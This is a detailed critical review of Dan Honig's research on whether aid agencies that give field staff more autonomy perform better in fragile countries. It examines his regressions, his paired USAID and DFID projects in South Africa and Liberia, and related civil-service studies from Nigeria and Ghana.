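With both country and sector effects, β₂ is about half its original size and is significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest conventional threshold. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.22. The ten-point move now goes with a drop of about 0.27 points for the least autonomous agency and about 0.01 for the most autonomous. Honig described the finding as robust to these controls, which is fair about its direction but overstates its strength.

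Most of the shrinkage comes when sector effects are added. Almost 2,000 projects without a sector code dropped out at that point, so the change of sample may account for some of it. But in fragile countries, less autonomous agencies may also do more of the kinds of work that tend to get low ratings. In that case, some of the original gap was due to the work the agencies did, not how they managed it.

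Honig also tested whether autonomous agencies pick the places where they will do well. He counted the projects that each agency completed in every combination of country, sector and year, more than 900,000 combinations, most of them necessarily empty. Agencies with more autonomy did not do relatively more or fewer projects as fragility rose. This is reassuring about where agencies work, but an agency can run the usual number of projects in a fragile country and still choose easier ones.

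### Work that is easy or hard to check

Honig's theory also implies that autonomy should matter most where outsiders can't easily verify the work. He tested this in his 2014 working paper but not in the published article. The working paper is an earlier version of the analysis with slightly different autonomy scores, and its main β₂ was 0.228.

The standard sector codes made it difficult to sort projects by how easy they are to monitor. The code for basic health care, for example, covers vaccination campaigns, but also nutrition, nursing and support for rural health systems. Honig therefore limited himself to a few sectors where the classification seemed clear. He put construction and services that are easy to monitor, such as roads and power lines, in one group and the administration of related fields in another. He reported no relationship between autonomy and success in the first group,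 and strong relationships in the second.

| Hard-to-check work | Projects | Fragility × autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Transport management | 39 | 1.716 |
| Agricultural policy and administration | 55 | 0.928 |
| Administration of social and welfare services | 160 | 0.561 |
| All administration and policy management | 1,530 | 0.192 |

The large estimates rest on very few projects. The coefficients for transport management imply that an agency with DFID's score would get ratings more than three points *higher* in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, on a scale where the best and worst grades are only five points apart. That difference is not credible, and it is more likely a result of fitting an equation to only 39 projects than a real effect of how transport ministries work.

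The pooled figure is much more useful, and it doesn't support the theory. If autonomy mattered more for hard-to-check work, β₂ should be larger for the 1,530 administrative projects than for the full sample. It is slightly smaller, at 0.192 compared with 0.228.

Honig ran one more test in an appendix, using all 9,313 projects in that version and letting β₂ differ for the easy-to-check and hard-to-check sectors. He wrote that the results confirmed the earlier ones. β₂ was only 0.036 higher for the hard-to-check sectors than the 0.227 for everything else. It was 0.072 higher for the easy-to-check sectors, with a standard error of 0.116. The second estimate is too imprecise to show that autonomy matters more for roads than for ministries. But if autonomy made no difference to roads and power lines, that difference should have been about −0.227, to cancel out the general effect, and the estimate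 is well above that.

Honig also pointed out that an agency that *could* pay for verified results may track its spending instead. A test based on sectors would then be poor evidence of what measurement can do at its best. That is a reason to think the test was weak. It leaves the claim about verifiability dependent on the theory and on case studies, while the claim about fragile countries has statistical support.

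### What a difference in slopes can show

Suppose that, on a perfect common scale, a tightly controlled agency's projects deserve ratings of 5.0 in Armenia and 4.45 in Nigeria, and a more autonomous agency's projects deserve 4.0 and 3.94. The tightly controlled agency does better in both countries. If the autonomous agency's projects instead deserved 5.5 and 5.44, it would do better in both. Honig's equation would give the same β₁ and β₂ in either case, because the agency effects remove the difference in level between the agencies and leave only the falls in ratings from Armenia to Nigeria, which are 0.55 and 0.06.

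The ratings therefore can't show that tight control is better for a Turkish road or anywhere else, or that judgment is better in Sudan. Honig noted in the working paper that less autonomous agencies might do better in stable countries, but that he could not tell from his data whether they did.

In one additional regression, Honig dropped the agency effects and rescaled the ratings so that each agency averaged about zero, which allowed him to give autonomy a term of its own. Once every agency has the same average, a flatter line and a steeper one have to cross somewhere near the middle, whatever the agencies' real merits. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that more autonomous agencies do worse in countries with a fragility score below about 10.5 and better above it. This matches the crossover that the theory describes, but because the rescaling would produce a crossover anyway, it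 isn't evidence that the agencies really compare this way.

Some descriptions of the findings go beyond what the data support. Green wrote that we can now show that flexible approaches "outperform conventional projects" in fragile states. In the article's abstract, Honig wrote that tight control "has negative effects, particularly in more unpredictable environments", but showing that it has negative effects overall requires comparing agencies' levels of performance. In a 2020 policy paper for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, he wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" that more navigation by judgment, where appropriate, can help everyone from the World Bank to small charities. Honig was also drawing on paired case studies that compared agencies directly. The regressions support only the narrower claim that the more autonomous agencies' ratings depended less on how fragile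 the country was.

### Nine agencies, one of them unusual

The study covers 9,312 projects, but autonomy varies only between agencies. KfW and GIZ share Germany's score, so there are only eight different values. With so few, one unusual agency can produce the whole pattern.

To address this problem, Honig ran a separate regression for each agency. The last column of the table below shows how much a project's rating changes with each extra point of fragility, in standard deviations of that agency's ratings.

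| Agency | Projects | Autonomy score | Change per point of fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 586 | 0.559 | −0.025 |
| Global Fund | 538 | 0.594 | −0.047 |
| World Bank | 3,531 | 0.608 | −0.037 |
| GIZ | 108 | 0.666 | −0.053 |
| KfW | 1,052 | 0.666 | −0.033 |
| JICA | 672 | 0.667 | −0.022 |
| Asian Development Bank | 999 | 0.669 | −0.067 |
| IFAD | 31 | 0.681 | −0.018 |
| DFID | 1,795 | 0.799 | −0.002 |

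At every agency, ratings fell as fragility increased, though only barely at DFID. Honig took this list as confirmation that autonomy softens the decline. DFID clearly fits that reading, but the other agencies fit it less well. The European Commission has the lowest autonomy score but one of the gentler slopes. Five agencies have almost identical autonomy scores, between 0.666 and 0.681, yet their slopes range from −0.018 to −0.067, which is most of the range in the table.

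The correlation between the nine scores and the nine slopes is about 0.4. Without DFID it is about −0.1, which leaves no relationship to explain, and weighting the agencies by their number of projects doesn't restore it. On this evidence, the finding is largely that DFID's ratings hardly fell in fragile countries while other agencies' ratings did. DFID's autonomy may be the reason, but so may anything else that set it apart, including how it rated projects.

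Honig wrote in the working paper that the results hold when any single agency is removed. The main regression gives more weight to agencies whose projects cover a wide range of fragility, so its result can differ from a simple correlation of nine slopes. Even so, it is hard to see from the table where the result would come from without DFID, and the later article does not include this check in its list.

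Honig also reduced the data to one number for each of the nine agencies, the gap between its average ratings in more and less fragile countries, and compared these gaps with the autonomy scores. More autonomous agencies had smaller gaps, and autonomy accounted for 43 percent of the variation between agencies. The result just missed significance at the 5 percent level. That is respectable for nine observations, but the result may depend heavily on DFID. Chris Kilby, an economist who discussed the paper at a conference in 2014, drew the first graph of the separate slopes. Honig included a version in his appendix, and it shows DFID alone in the top right corner.

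### Whether the scale measures autonomy

None of the five indicators concerns an agency's own field staff, and three of them record how an agency treats recipient governments. Honig argued that an agency that worries about scandal and needs quick results will be reluctant to hand money to a ministry's accountants and, for the same reasons, will control its own staff tightly. That is plausible, but an agency might also give its country director great freedom because it doesn't trust the government.

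The survey of experts is the best reply, since its questions were directly about field offices. When Honig put its ratings into the equation in place of his scale, β₂ was again positive and significant, though only at the 10 percent level with country effects. But both measures are fixed over time, and the Paris surveys date from 2005 to 2010 while the projects go back to 1994. An agency may have changed a good deal in between. Honig let each agency's average project rating vary from year to year, which made almost no difference to β₂. This accounts for changes in an agency's general performance, but it can't correct a score that was wrong for the 1990s.

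The scale might instead measure good management in general. Donors signed the Paris Declaration because they thought its principles would improve aid, so an agency that follows them may just be well run. To check this, Honig repeated the analysis with two other indexes of donor quality and some of their components. None gave a significant result, and he concluded that none came close to autonomy in strength.

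That comparison is flawed because it mixes units. Honig wrote that he had converted all the scales to standard deviations, but the autonomy figure in his table is still the original 0.228, which is the effect of going from 0 to 1 on the scale. A standard deviation of autonomy is 0.058, so the comparable figure is about 0.013. Two of the rival measures have effects of 0.012 and 0.014. They overlap with his scale more than the other measures do because they also count things like untied aid and the use of recipient governments' systems. Honig's estimate is about the same size as the estimates for those two measures, but more precise.

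Two other measures do support his case. Agencies with better overall scores on one index, the Quality of Official Development Assistance, tended to have slightly steeper declines, as did agencies with better scores on its efficiency component. If good management of every kind protected projects in fragile countries, that shouldn't happen.

Honig found a more direct hint that local knowledge is involved. For six of the agencies, he could work out roughly which countries had a field office. Having an office had no clear relationship with project ratings overall, but it went with better ratings at more autonomous agencies. At DFID's level of autonomy, projects in countries with an office scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher than projects in countries without one. At the Asian Development Bank's level, they scored about 0.03 lower. This pattern makes sense, because an office is of little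 use if its staff aren't allowed to act on what they learn. But the differences are tiny. The records were also messy, and Honig had to assume that any office without a known opening date had always been there.

### Agencies that rate themselves

Every rating came from the agency that ran the project, or from evaluators it employed or hired. If an agency overrates all its projects equally, the agency effects correct for it. The insecure agencies have the strongest reason to inflate their ratings. If they inflate the ratings of their worst projects most, their ratings will fall less in fragile countries, which would hide Honig's result and could not create it.

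Honig himself identified a more serious problem. Autonomous agencies may give staff more freedom in rating projects as well as in running them, and staff may rate most generously in fragile countries, where expectations are low. DFID's line would then be flat because its evaluators made allowances for the setting.

Honig answered that ratings fall as fragility rises, which would not happen if they were arbitrary. He also checked whether the result depended on who did the rating: project staff, the agency's own evaluation office or an outside contractor. When he accounted for this, β₂ was 0.199, almost the same as before.

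But that regression let the evaluators differ only in their general generosity and in how it varied with the agency's autonomy. The main concern is that their generosity also varied with fragility. The regression in the 2014 working paper allowed for this, and its estimate of β₂ was 0.112, about half of the original 0.228. For each additional point of fragility, ratings by project staff also seemed to fall by 0.023 less than those by outside contractors, although this could be chance. Honig described the relationship between autonomy and fragility as unchanged, despite the drop in β₂. The coefficient was still statistically significant, and the smaller set of projects may explain part of the drop.

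Honig also read the original papers for about a dozen projects in the World Bank's archives, including letters, handwritten notes and financial records. He chose pairs of similar projects with very different ratings, such as two phases of one programme, waited many months so that he would forget which was which, and then scored each project himself. His scores never differed from the Bank's by more than one point, so the Bank's ratings distinguish good projects from bad ones. But we can't learn much about a difference of half a point from a dozen projects, and the worry concerns DFID more than the World Bank.

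Even perfectly honest evaluators could give misleading ratings, because they judge a project largely by its own objectives, and staff with wide discretion may be able to change those objectives when conditions get worse. The rating improves whether staff are adapting as Honig hopes or replacing a hard goal with an easy one.

### Whether fragility means unpredictability

Honig's theory is about settings that change in unpredictable ways. The State Fragility Index also covers economic and social development, so a very poor country can score badly for 20 years even if nothing unpredictable happens there. Honig defended using the index by pointing out that practitioners treat fragility and unpredictability as closely linked, and that the World Bank has called fragile states "more unstable and unpredictable" than others.

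In the working paper he tried two alternatives. One was a World Bank measure of violence, on the grounds that violent places are hard to predict. The other was Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, since an outsider needs local knowledge to get around corrupt officials. Both results were in the direction he expected, but they were weak and not statistically significant. The effect of violence almost disappeared when he also included fragility.

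Honig also found that the main result holds with any one of the index's four parts: security, political, economic or social. He presented this as a sign of strength, and it does show that the result doesn't depend on a single part, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. If the economic or social part alone gives the same result, autonomous agencies may be coping better with poverty, or with ministries that are short of trained staff, and sudden change may have little to do with it. The difference matters to an agency deciding whether to trust its staff in a poor but stable country.

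### The agencies that are missing

Honig's autonomy scores cover 33 donors, and he pointed out that none of the ten least autonomous are among the nine he studied. In fact, the bottom 14 are all absent, since the European Commission, the least autonomous agency in the sample, ranks 19th. The missing donors include Australia, Italy, South Korea and the United States, which ranks 30th with a score of 0.36. Honig thought it plausible that insecure agencies are less willing to rate their projects or publish the results, because some of the ratings would be embarrassing.

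Honig argued that the gap probably makes his result harder to find, since any effect of autonomy is less visible when autonomy varies little. The one exception he could think of was that agencies with very little autonomy might cope better with fragility than those in the middle, which the data would miss. He considered this unlikely, though tight control might work better when an agency applies it fully than when it applies it partially.

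Applying the formula to the missing agencies is guesswork. At the American score, it predicts that ratings fall by almost a full point between Armenia and Nigeria. For Ireland, which has the highest score, 0.88, it predicts slightly better ratings in Nigeria than in Armenia, which suggests that a linear relationship can't hold for every agency. USAID is not in these regressions, although Congress's treatment of it is Honig's main example of how political pressure affects aid. USAID gave its projects no overall rating, so Honig could compare it with DFID only by going to see what the two agencies had done.

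## British and American projects side by side in Liberia and South Africa

To compare the two agencies directly, Honig studied eight of their projects in Liberia and South Africa. He paired each of the four USAID projects with a DFID project that had similar aims in the same country. He could then ask which of the two had done better, a question he couldn't answer with the regressions.

Honig chose the pairs to vary both conditions in his theory. South Africa was fairly predictable, while Liberia was just emerging from two decades of conflict. In each country he compared one pair of health projects, whose results outsiders can check fairly easily, and one pair of projects that tried to make government work better, whose results are much harder to check. He conducted more than 135 interviews in all. The table follows the grid Honig showed in a 2019 lecture.

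| Country | Work | Setting | Results | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | HIV and AIDS | More predictable | Easier to check | USAID |
| Liberia | Health services | Less predictable | Easier to check | DFID |
| South Africa | Municipal government | More predictable | Harder to check | DFID |
| Liberia | National government | Less predictable | Harder to check | DFID |

This fits Honig's theory, which gives tight control its best chance with the most verifiable task in the most stable setting.

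### Two agencies with very different overseers

DFID was a separate ministry led by a cabinet member. USAID reported to the Secretary of State, and its budget was less secure and came with more instructions. Congress "earmarks" much of the money, meaning that the law specifies what the agency must spend it on. Honig cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that almost three-quarters of the funding in the 2005 foreign operations law was earmarked, and he thought the share was probably higher for USAID. The main American aid law ran to 384 pages, while comparable British legislation came to fewer than 40.

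DFID had stable budgets and strong support in Parliament. In 2015, after the South African municipal projects had ended, Parliament wrote into law a target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid.

The agencies also described their appetite for risk differently, USAID as "conservative" and DFID as "relatively high". In Honig's South African interviews, the word "Congress" came up 13 times and "Parliament" once, in a comparison of the two agencies. Thirteen mentions is not many across dozens of interviews, but the remarks were often vivid. One senior official said Congress had kept USAID "under siege" for more than 30 years.

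On Honig's autonomy scale, USAID scores 0.36 and DFID 0.80, which puts them 30th and 2nd among 33 donors. That gap is nearly twice as wide as the one between the most and least autonomous agencies in his regressions, so the paired projects add a kind of agency that the regressions leave out. But the pairs compare extremes, so they can't show whether an agency in the middle, such as the World Bank, would do better by giving its staff more freedom.

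### Training days and resident advisers

In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID both tried to help South African municipalities manage their money and deliver services. The second phase of USAID's Local Governance Support Program ran from 2004 to 2010, and DFID's Consolidation of Municipal Transformation Programme ran from 2003 to 2009. The projects were almost the same size, and both relied on contractors. Both aimed to make municipal staff better at accounting, billing and managing debt.

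USAID mostly sent trainers. A trainer would arrive in a town on an agreed date, hold a session on a topic such as credit control, often in a conference room, and leave after a day or two. Trainers then confirmed that the session had taken place and counted the attendees. The official indicator of success was that everyone in the finance department and the municipal secretariat had received training.

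DFID paid for advisers who lived in the municipalities for two or three years. Each began by assessing the town's administration and writing a workplan, then reported progress on that plan monthly and quarterly. In its documents, DFID asked the advisers to mentor managers and "unblock delivery obstacles", and left each adviser to find out what the obstacles were. Honig compared this to a professor who lets students write the exam, sit it and grade themselves. He regarded it as very loose control, which made the comparison with USAID's project clearer because there was no doubt which of the two was more tightly controlled.

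Even people who worked on USAID's project doubted that the training did much good. One trainer said that visiting trainers had no authority over the staff they taught, who sometimes said they had other priorities and no time. Michelle Layte, who headed implementation towards the end, said the project used its indicators because they were easier to count, and that it chased numbers more as the deadline for its target approached. Another person involved called this counting "bums on seats". The attendance figures were accurate, but they were a poor measure of whether a town managed its money better.

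DFID's advisers achieved more, though not everywhere. Project staff and people in the towns told Honig that advisers had changed some municipal practices, and several said that a permanent presence kept the project from being "sidelined". If managers were too busy one week, a resident adviser could try again the next, or start with a problem that mattered more to them. DFID judged the project uneven but found "highly positive examples in selected municipalities", which it linked to good judgment calls. Honig reported that the South African government used the project as a model for its own municipal support programme, Project Consolidate. This is good evidence that officials liked the approach, but weaker evidence that towns collected more revenue or delivered better services.

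People in the towns remembered DFID's advisers, but Honig repeatedly had to remind them that USAID's project had existed. One long-serving municipal manager did not remember USAID at all, although it had provided the town with training and an adviser. This is weaker evidence of a project's usefulness than it seems, because people remember a colleague of two years better than a visitor who came for a day, even if neither was much use. Honig also held these interviews in 2013, several years after the work.

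The projects differed in more than how tightly headquarters controlled them. Two years of an adviser's time is far more help than two days of training, whoever sets the goals. Resident advisers might have done just as well with strict targets, in which case the results would be evidence for using resident advisers rather than for relying on judgment.

Honig replies that measurement helped determine the kind of help USAID offered. According to his working paper, USAID considered placing advisers in the towns at the start but decided against it, partly because it would have struggled to measure their work consistently. It later placed some advisers, who reported on things like meetings held and guidelines drafted. They made little impression, but some stayed only briefly, so it is unclear whether the targets or the short stays were to blame.

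### How the weaker project came to look better

USAID delivered all the training sessions it had promised, so it recorded the project as a success. DFID's evaluation drew on accounts from people in the towns, and it reported some good results but also places where the money had achieved very little. A politician who compared the official verdicts would have congratulated USAID and asked DFID to explain its failures.

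Honig calls the American record a façade, but nobody had to lie to create it. An agency can nearly always meet a target for holding training sessions because it decides whether they happen. It has much less control over whether a town's finance department changes how it works. If the agency counts only the sessions, it will report success whether or not the department changes.

Honig asked both agencies for their records under freedom of information rules. USAID gave him expense reports, attendance lists and training materials, but he couldn't tell from them whether anyone had learned anything or put it to use. DFID gave him some quarterly reports, in which advisers assessed how well they were carrying out plans they had written themselves. An outsider couldn't judge either project from these records. USAID's were more detailed and easier to verify, which could easily be mistaken for evidence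 that its project had worked.

This kind of reporting can also stop an agency from learning. The second phase of USAID's project used a model very similar to the first. At least one person on the second project said the team clearly sensed that the training was failing, but they had to provide more of it to meet their targets. By some accounts, USAID eventually tried advisers because South African officials had seen how the two projects compared and pressed it to change. If so, USAID got the useful information from the people it was trying to help, not from its own indicators.

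DFID's method has a weakness that the case doesn't test. Advisers who set their own goals and report on their own progress could also create a false appearance of success, using confident prose instead of attendance figures. Honig found that DFID's evaluation was candid about failure. DFID could be candid because its funding was fairly safe, and an agency with less secure funding might get much less honest reports from the same arrangement.

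### A finance office in Liberia's health ministry

In 2006 Liberia's health ministry had not produced a financial statement for more than a decade and did not know where its money was going. The minister, whom Honig describes as strong and reform-minded, asked USAID to help set up an office of financial management. USAID declined, so the minister asked DFID, which liked the idea and quickly began work.

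DFID's staff in Liberia soon concluded that the new office had the wrong people in it. They had no figures to support this, because the office was too new for anyone to measure its performance, but they arranged for replacements. By 2014, Honig wrote, the office was thriving and had a reputation for professionalism.

DFID's staff were acting on soft information. If DFID had instead managed the office by a target, such as publishing accounts within a year, the wrong team would have had most of a year to fail before headquarters noticed, and the minister might have lost patience. We don't know that the original team would have failed, only that DFID's staff thought so and that the replacement team did well.

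USAID first refused to help set up the office. It offered to help after the American ambassador stepped in, but on a much slower timetable. A proposal that needed an ambassador's help was still at a disadvantage against one that an agency's local staff could simply start.

The agencies also funded health care differently. DFID set up a fund that pooled several donors' money under a board of donors and ministry officials. According to Devex, an aid industry news site, Irish Aid and the United Nations also supported it. Some USAID decision makers wanted to contribute, but congressional rules stopped them from mixing American money with other donors'. USAID instead built a parallel system. It cost more to run, and its preset targets needed frequent, expensive revision because conditions in Liberia kept changing.

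USAID's staff in Liberia seem to have judged the situation much as DFID's did, but a law stopped them from acting on that judgment, and more freedom from headquarters would not have changed that. The episode therefore supports Honig's point about political overseers more directly than his point about managers who don't trust their staff.

A Global Fund investigation (2022) later found systemic fraud by ministry staff who handled the Fund's grants, with improper spending or other wrongdoing in 91 percent of the expenditures it reviewed. These were another donor's grants, long after DFID's intervention, so the finding can't be used to judge the office that DFID helped to create. But it shows that a ministry with a well-regarded finance office can have serious fraud in the following decade. Outside control did not prevent the fraud either. The investigators found that the fiscal agent, whose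 job included overseeing the spending, had been ineffective and that some of its staff had misappropriated money.

Honig's grid classifies the Liberian health work as verifiable, presumably because people can count clinics and treatments. A finance office is much harder to assess from outside, so that case is evidence that judgment helps with hard-to-check work in an unpredictable country. It is weaker evidence on whether judgment also helps there with easily counted work such as vaccination. *Journey without Maps*, the Liberia chapter of Honig's book, links judgment to relatively better performance in the country overall. Honig also compared the agencies' attempts to strengthen the national government there.

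### The pair that tight control won

The result was reversed in South Africa's HIV projects. *A new perspective on aid delivery* (Devpolicy, 2018), Richard Curtain's review of Honig's book, describes the American project as highly successful at reducing mother-to-child transmission of HIV. The project concentrated on a measurable output, getting antiretroviral drugs to the women who needed them. DFID took a more open-ended approach in the same setting and failed because it did not focus on delivering a simple output like this.

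Counting works well here because the output is closely tied to the outcome. A clinic can test a pregnant woman for HIV, give her drugs that greatly reduce the risk to her baby, and test the baby after the birth. Researchers had already established that the drugs work, so treating more women will usually protect more babies. Counting how many people attend a training session gives no similar assurance that the training helps. Clinic staff may still need local knowledge to persuade women to come, but they already know what treatment to provide.

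DFID's freedom seems to have been a handicap. In his lecture, Honig presents this pair of projects as an example of too much navigation by judgment, which fits his expectation that the benefits of autonomy peak and then fall as autonomy increases. Staff who may pursue any worthwhile aim can easily spread their efforts over several, even when one is plainly the best use of the money.

But money may explain part of the result. The American project belonged to the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), one of the largest health programmes any government has run abroad. Health GAP (2019), an AIDS campaign group, put PEPFAR's investment in South Africa since 2004 at nearly $4 billion and called the programme among the most successful aid efforts in the world. With that much money, it might have done well under looser management. Health GAP also credited South Africa's own increased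 funding and planning with expanding the use of proven methods against the disease, so PEPFAR was not responsible for all of the improvement.

People who favour PEPFAR's targets face the same difficulty. An opinion article on Devex argued that "targets drive action", citing PEPFAR's 2011 pledges to support treatment for 6 million people by 2013 and to prioritise preventing transmission from mother to child. PEPFAR passed the treatment target, but its funding for this work rose over the same two years, so the result can't be credited to the target alone. The article also acknowledged that PEPFAR later continued to deliver services and save lives without such targets.

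Honig has become more confident about this pair over time. In 2014 he wrote that the net effect of autonomy on the most measurable tasks in the most predictable settings "may be negative". By 2020 he wrote that a tight focus on outcomes is "indeed the best strategy" in such cases. His regressions can't support the stronger wording, and a single pair in which the more successful project belonged to an enormous programme is weak evidence for it. The claim is still plausible, mainly because it is easy to see why a count of women treated would guide staff well.

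Neither agency tried giving its staff a firm target for fewer infected babies and letting them decide how to reach it. For a task this easy to check, that might have worked better than either agency's approach. Honig thinks cash-on-delivery aid, which works this way, does better than both approaches when verification is really easy.

### What the pairs add to the statistics

The regressions show that DFID's ratings held up unusually well in fragile countries, but they don't explain why. In the municipal pair, Honig could trace the pressure from Washington to the training room. One person who had worked with contractors for both agencies recalled hearing that "the Congress wants these numbers", but did not recall anyone mentioning the British Parliament that way. A contractor's employee said that USAID pushed the managers and the managers pushed the staff. Another, who had worked for several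 contractors, described pressure to "document more than do".

Other interviews fit Aghion and Tirole's model, in which staff who can't use what they learn stop trying to learn it. One USAID employee said very few of her colleagues learned much about the world just beyond the embassy walls, because they had no way to use the knowledge. Project ratings would not show this loss of curiosity, and it would be hard to detect without asking people.

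The two municipal projects are also a fairly demanding test of one part of the theory. South Africa was stable enough for plans to last, so tight control should have done relatively little damage there. USAID's project still did worse, which suggests that targets can do harm when the work is hard to check, even if nothing unexpected happens. This evidence matters because Honig's statistics gave little support to the claim that it makes a difference how easily work can be checked.

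Case studies will probably remain important for this kind of work. *Navigation by Judgement*, a blog post on Honig's book, quotes his figure that 64.9 percent of rigorous evaluations of aid between 2000 and 2012 were in health, and only 3.3 percent concerned efforts to improve public management. Honig's explanation is that rigorous evaluation is also difficult when nobody can measure the result from outside or say what would have happened without the project. There is therefore the least other evidence to compare with his interviews in the areas where judgment should matter most.

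### One researcher and two agencies

What happened inside the projects is much better evidence than the count of three wins to one, because there are only four pairs. If a coin toss had decided each pair, there would be 16 equally likely sets of winners. Under Honig's theory, if DFID wins one pair, it should also win any pair that is harder on one dimension and no easier on the other. Six of the 16 sets meet that condition, so chance alone would produce results that fit the theory more than a third of the time.

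All four pairs also compare the same two agencies, which differed in many ways besides how they treated their field staff. USAID's insecurity limited its hiring of full-time employees, and contractors filled some supervisory roles. An agency with too few of its own people in the field may rely on counting because it has nobody there to form a judgment. If DFID was the better agency overall, it might have won most comparisons whatever its management style. Its loss on HIV is evidence against that explanation. This makes the conclusion depend even more on the HIV pair, where the American side had exceptional resources.

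Honig developed the theory, chose the cases, conducted the interviews and decided which projects had done better. He had also been special assistant and then adviser to successive Liberian finance ministers, according to his biography at the IGC, a research centre on economic growth. That experience probably helped him find the right people and notice when an official account was misleading, but it may also have given him views about the agencies before he started. He had tried to score the World Bank's projects blind, but he could hardly do so with these, because anyone who reads about a project with resident advisers and no numerical targets can guess that it was DFID's.

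Many of the people Honig interviewed had something to gain from his conclusion. Field staff generally like having more say in their work, and a trainer whose sessions failed may prefer to blame the targets. Honig acknowledged in his working paper that aid workers may tell stories about rules that got in their way, but not about the many times when rules prevented a mistake. Town officials had less reason to defend either agency's management, though they might well prefer a free adviser to a day of training.

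The HIV pair is a reason to discount such complaints somewhat. A PEPFAR official told Honig that targets came from above and that the numbers had to add up to meet "these arbitrary goals". Staff on the municipal project said almost the same about their targets, but of the two projects, only PEPFAR's succeeded.

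## Evidence from civil services, field experiments and later aid data

Honig compared nine agencies in his regressions and two in his case studies, so one unusual agency, DFID, could shape both sets of results. A national civil service offers a larger sample, with dozens of organisations that follow the same laws and hire from the same pool of recruits. Several of them often do the same kind of work. In experiments, a lottery decides which officials get more freedom or closer supervision, so other differences between them tend to even out. Few of these researchers set out to test Honig's theory, but their results bear on it.

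### Boreholes in Nigeria and progress reports in Ghana

In the late 2000s the Nigerian government sent teams of engineers and civil society representatives to check on projects that accounted for a tenth of its federal social spending. The projects were scheduled to take 12 months, and the teams visited the sites 18 months after officials had approved the work. They had to support their reports with photographs, video or other material. For 38 percent of the projects, they found no hard evidence that anyone had attempted the work.

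For *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), the economists Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger coded the teams' reports on about 4,700 projects run by 63 federal organisations. Three-quarters were small infrastructure projects, most commonly boreholes. The economists also scored each organisation from interviews with its senior managers. They found that organisations that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that made more use of incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

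In *Management and bureaucratic effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017) looked for the same pattern in Ghana. Nobody had inspected Ghanaian projects on that scale, so they used the progress reports that each organisation must file. At least two coders graded each of 3,628 projects from 1 (no action) to 5 (target met or passed). Only about a third of this work was infrastructure or procurement, and more than half was policy work or monitoring, training and managing staff.

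In both countries the researchers compared organisations doing the same type of project, which was possible because the organisations' work overlaps so much. In Nigeria, for example, 18 organisations build boreholes. The table shows how much a project's chance of being started or finished changes when its organisation scores one standard deviation higher on each kind of management.

| Management practice | Nigeria, started | Nigeria, finished | Ghana, started | Ghana, finished |
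|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +15% | +16% | +20% | +27% |
| Incentives and monitoring | −16% | −10% | −8% | −12% |

Unlike Honig's regressions, these figures compare levels of performance, and organisations with more autonomy got more done. The Nigerian grades also came from outsiders who had seen the site, which makes them better evidence than an agency's rating of its own work.

The Nigerian result doesn't fit well with Honig's views on verifiability, though. An inspector can easily see whether a borehole exists, so monitoring should have done relatively well there. Perhaps Nigeria's instability made autonomy valuable anyway, but autonomy was associated with at least as large an advantage in Ghana, which is more stable. That comparison is weak evidence, because the two surveys used different questions and the Ghanaian work was on average harder to check, which on Honig's account would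 make judgment more valuable.

Nobody assigned these management styles at random. Managers may watch staff more closely *because* projects are stalling, which would make monitoring look harmful even if it helped. The scores are also broad. "Autonomy" covers flexibility, but also whether officials understand their role in the organisation, which a strict manager can make clear too. If freedom produces the gains, one would expect the officials who supposedly have it to notice it, but in Ghana the results were weaker when the researchers relied on junior officials' accounts of management instead of their seniors' accounts.

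Rasul and colleagues found no sign that autonomy went with more corruption or less output, which is some evidence against the rival view that staff mostly misuse freedom. In Nigeria, they found some evidence that autonomy helped projects get started in organisations where officials reported seeing colleagues break the rules for their own benefit. The Ghanaian data showed little of this.

The penalty associated with incentives and monitoring was larger where officials had served longer. Rasul and colleagues thought this was consistent with staff learning over time to game the measures.

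Ghana's organisations write their own progress reports, so a weak organisation could hide its failures. To check, the researchers matched 14 percent of the projects to outside audits, which supported 94 percent of the grades. Where the audits disagreed, the project was still at least partly complete. These results are reassuring about the reports' honesty, but less so about their content. *How does government get better?* (Obeng-Yeboah, Adjabeng and colleagues, 2025), a brief by Ghanaian officials and World Bank researchers, describes the civil service's reporting as largely template-driven, focused on activities and staffing, and very uneven in quality. An auditor can confirm from such reports that a ministry held its workshops, but not that the workshops were useful.

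### Clear in advance or clear afterwards

Rasul, Rogger and Williams returned to the Ghanaian data in *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* (2020), which covers 45 organisations. This time they asked which tasks suit which kind of management, a question much closer to Honig's than anyone else's in this section.

They distinguished clarity before a task from clarity after it. A task is clear beforehand if managers can define precisely what staff should do, and clear afterwards if people can tell whether staff did it. Buying 20 computers is clear at both points. Helping families after a flood is hard to specify before anyone knows where the water will go, but an auditor can later find out how many families got shelter. Advising a minister on coordination between departments may be unclear both before and after.

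Incentives and monitoring were associated with lower task completion overall, but the association was weaker for tasks that were clear beforehand. This fits Honig's theory fairly well. Managers can write a sensible target only if they know what they will want, and they may not know, for example because circumstances will change.

The other result is that autonomy had a stronger positive link with completion when a task was clear *afterwards*. This does not fit Honig's theory, which implies that judgment should gain its advantage where results are hard to check. *A balancing act of management approaches*, a summary from Williams's university department, the Blavatnik School of Government, combines the two findings: autonomy does best, compared with incentives and monitoring, on tasks that are hard to define in advance but possible to assess later.

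One explanation is measurement error. If nobody can tell whether staff completed a task, the coders could not tell either, and their grades would contain more errors. These errors tend to hide any real relationship, so autonomy might help just as much with unclear tasks without the data showing it.

Clarity afterwards is also a less demanding standard than verifiability. A coder needs to know only whether officials produced the promised output, not whether it served its purpose, so USAID's municipal training in South Africa would have scored very well on clarity.

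Still, the finding makes sense. It describes what Wilson called craft work, and staff who know that someone will eventually check what they achieved have less opportunity to waste their freedom.

The summary also reports that Ghanaian departments that scored highly on one style of management tended to score highly on the other, and that higher overall scores went with more completed tasks. The negative figure for monitoring therefore describes organisations that monitor more than others with the *same* level of autonomy. It does not support dropping monitoring without replacing it.

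### Later evidence from aid

DFID's ratings may have held up in fragile countries because of something peculiar to DFID. Honig (2020), in *Information, power, and location*, tested this by looking for the same pattern within a single agency, the World Bank, using records of which staff worked where. Posting staff to a country had little effect on whether projects succeeded there. The location of people with the power to decide mattered more, and in the most fragile states, projects did better when senior staff with that power were in the country.

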